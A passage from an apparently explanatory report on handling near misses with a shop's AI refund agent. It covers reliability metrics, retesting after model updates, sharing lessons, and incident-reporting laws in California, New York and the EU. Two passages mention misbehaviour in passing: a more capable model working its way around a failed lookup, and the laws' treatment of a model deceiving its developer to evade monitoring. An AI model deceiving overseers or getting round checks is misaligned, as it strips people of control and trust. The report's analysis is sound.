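Finally, the team should check what a reported success rate means. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* contrasts pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, with pass^k, the chance that all of them do. Before the fix, the shop's agent behaved correctly in 18 of 20 replays, which gives a pass@5 of 100% and a pass^5 of about 55%. Pass@k may be enough for a programmer who can throw away four bad drafts, but the shop needs pass^k because it pays out money on every attempt.

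### Why a new model version reopens the question

The 299 clean runs tested one version of the model with one set of instructions and tools. When the supplier replaces the model, the new one may handle the error message better or worse, and the team can't tell which from the old runs. Even a more capable model could handle it worse, because a model that is better at completing tasks might be more likely to find a way around a failed lookup.

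Other changes can have the same effect. In the abstract of *It's Never the Thing That Broke* (QCon San Francisco, 2026), Vanessa Huerta Granda, who manages resilience engineering at the lender Enova, lists new tools, permissions and prompts alongside model updates. She warns that the system may already be different by the time a team has investigated an incident and acted on it. Human teams change too, but experienced staff such as nurses don't start working in a completely different way overnight.

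Some lessons therefore stay true longer than others. "The payment system must add up an order's refunds" will hold for any agent, or for a careless employee. "The agent hands the case to staff when it receives an error" describes one configuration, so the shop should write the model version and the date next to it.

The shop should keep the test conversations and run them again before each change goes live. If a run costs 10p, 299 of them cost about £30, roughly half of an average second refund. The shop should also ask its supplier for a fixed model version and notice of updates, so that the model doesn't change unannounced in the middle of a sale. Some old instructions may have become unnecessary, and the shop should test removing them in the same way.

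For the same reason, the shop should keep counting after the fix. If the payment rule suddenly starts blocking several second refunds per 1,000 conversations, customers are still safe, but the agent's behaviour has changed and the team has a new near miss to review.

### Share the lesson

The facilitator writes one page, and the people involved correct it before anyone else reads it. The page covers the conditions, the sequence of events, the changes and the test results. In line with Tinsley and colleagues' findings on wording, it describes the near miss by what could have happened: "The shop would have paid eight customers twice if a clerk had not happened to open the batch."

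The team first sends the page to people with a similar setup. The developers of another agent at the shop, which reschedules deliveries, discover that they copied the same lookup code. The team also sends the page to the supplier, with the relevant log entries and the request for a warning. Madsen and colleagues found that airlines improved after other airlines' accidents, so other companies that use the tool could benefit too. However, there is no obvious place to send the page where those companies would see it. Sidhu and colleagues report that AI, unlike older high-risk fields, has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses.

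A page in a shared folder is easy to forget, so a month later the supervisor asks the team to say from memory what to do if the agent can't find something, as Muñoz and colleagues' advice on recall would suggest. She also checks whether all four actions are complete.

### Reporting laws and candour

Some companies must report certain incidents to the authorities, and the deadlines can be shorter than the time a good debrief takes. California's law is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's rules are in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). That act amends the state's RAISE Act and has since become law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

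| Law | Whom it binds | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same kind of developer, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | 72 hours after determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that such an incident has occurred |
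| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

Both American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Their narrow definition of a critical safety incident covers catastrophic harm as well as deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Such deception counts even if it causes no harm, whereas the EU's definition requires actual harm.

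In July 2026, the EU adopted an amending regulation that postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, give the same dates for the duty to report incidents. Providers of the largest general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, as the European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance.

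None of these laws requires the shop to report its second refunds. The shop did not train the model, and the list of high-risk uses in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes granting or reclaiming public benefits but not refunding customers. Other laws, such as those on personal data, and the shop's contracts may still require it to tell somebody.

When a reporting law applies, it can make people less candid. New York's deadline can begin when a developer has learned enough for a "reasonable belief", so an engineer who writes "I think this is one of those incidents" may start it. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Both states exempt the reports from public records requests, but New York's regulator must consider passing them to the attorney general, who can bring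 a case for the penalty. Lawyers may therefore advise staff to write less down or postpone the debrief.

No study appears to have measured how often that happens. The counterargument is that without a legal duty, companies may say nothing, and a regulator can't warn others about an incident it has never heard of. A company can also meet the deadline without rushing the debrief, because California and New York let a developer amend its first report and the EU accepts an incomplete one.

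A company bound by these laws can therefore have a lawyer send the known facts from the logs on time, while the team holds its debrief separately. The facilitator should tell people beforehand who may see the notes. The notes should contain observations and decisions, not guesses about who broke the law. They still won't be secret, and a company that claims they are will lose its staff's trust the first time a court asks for them.
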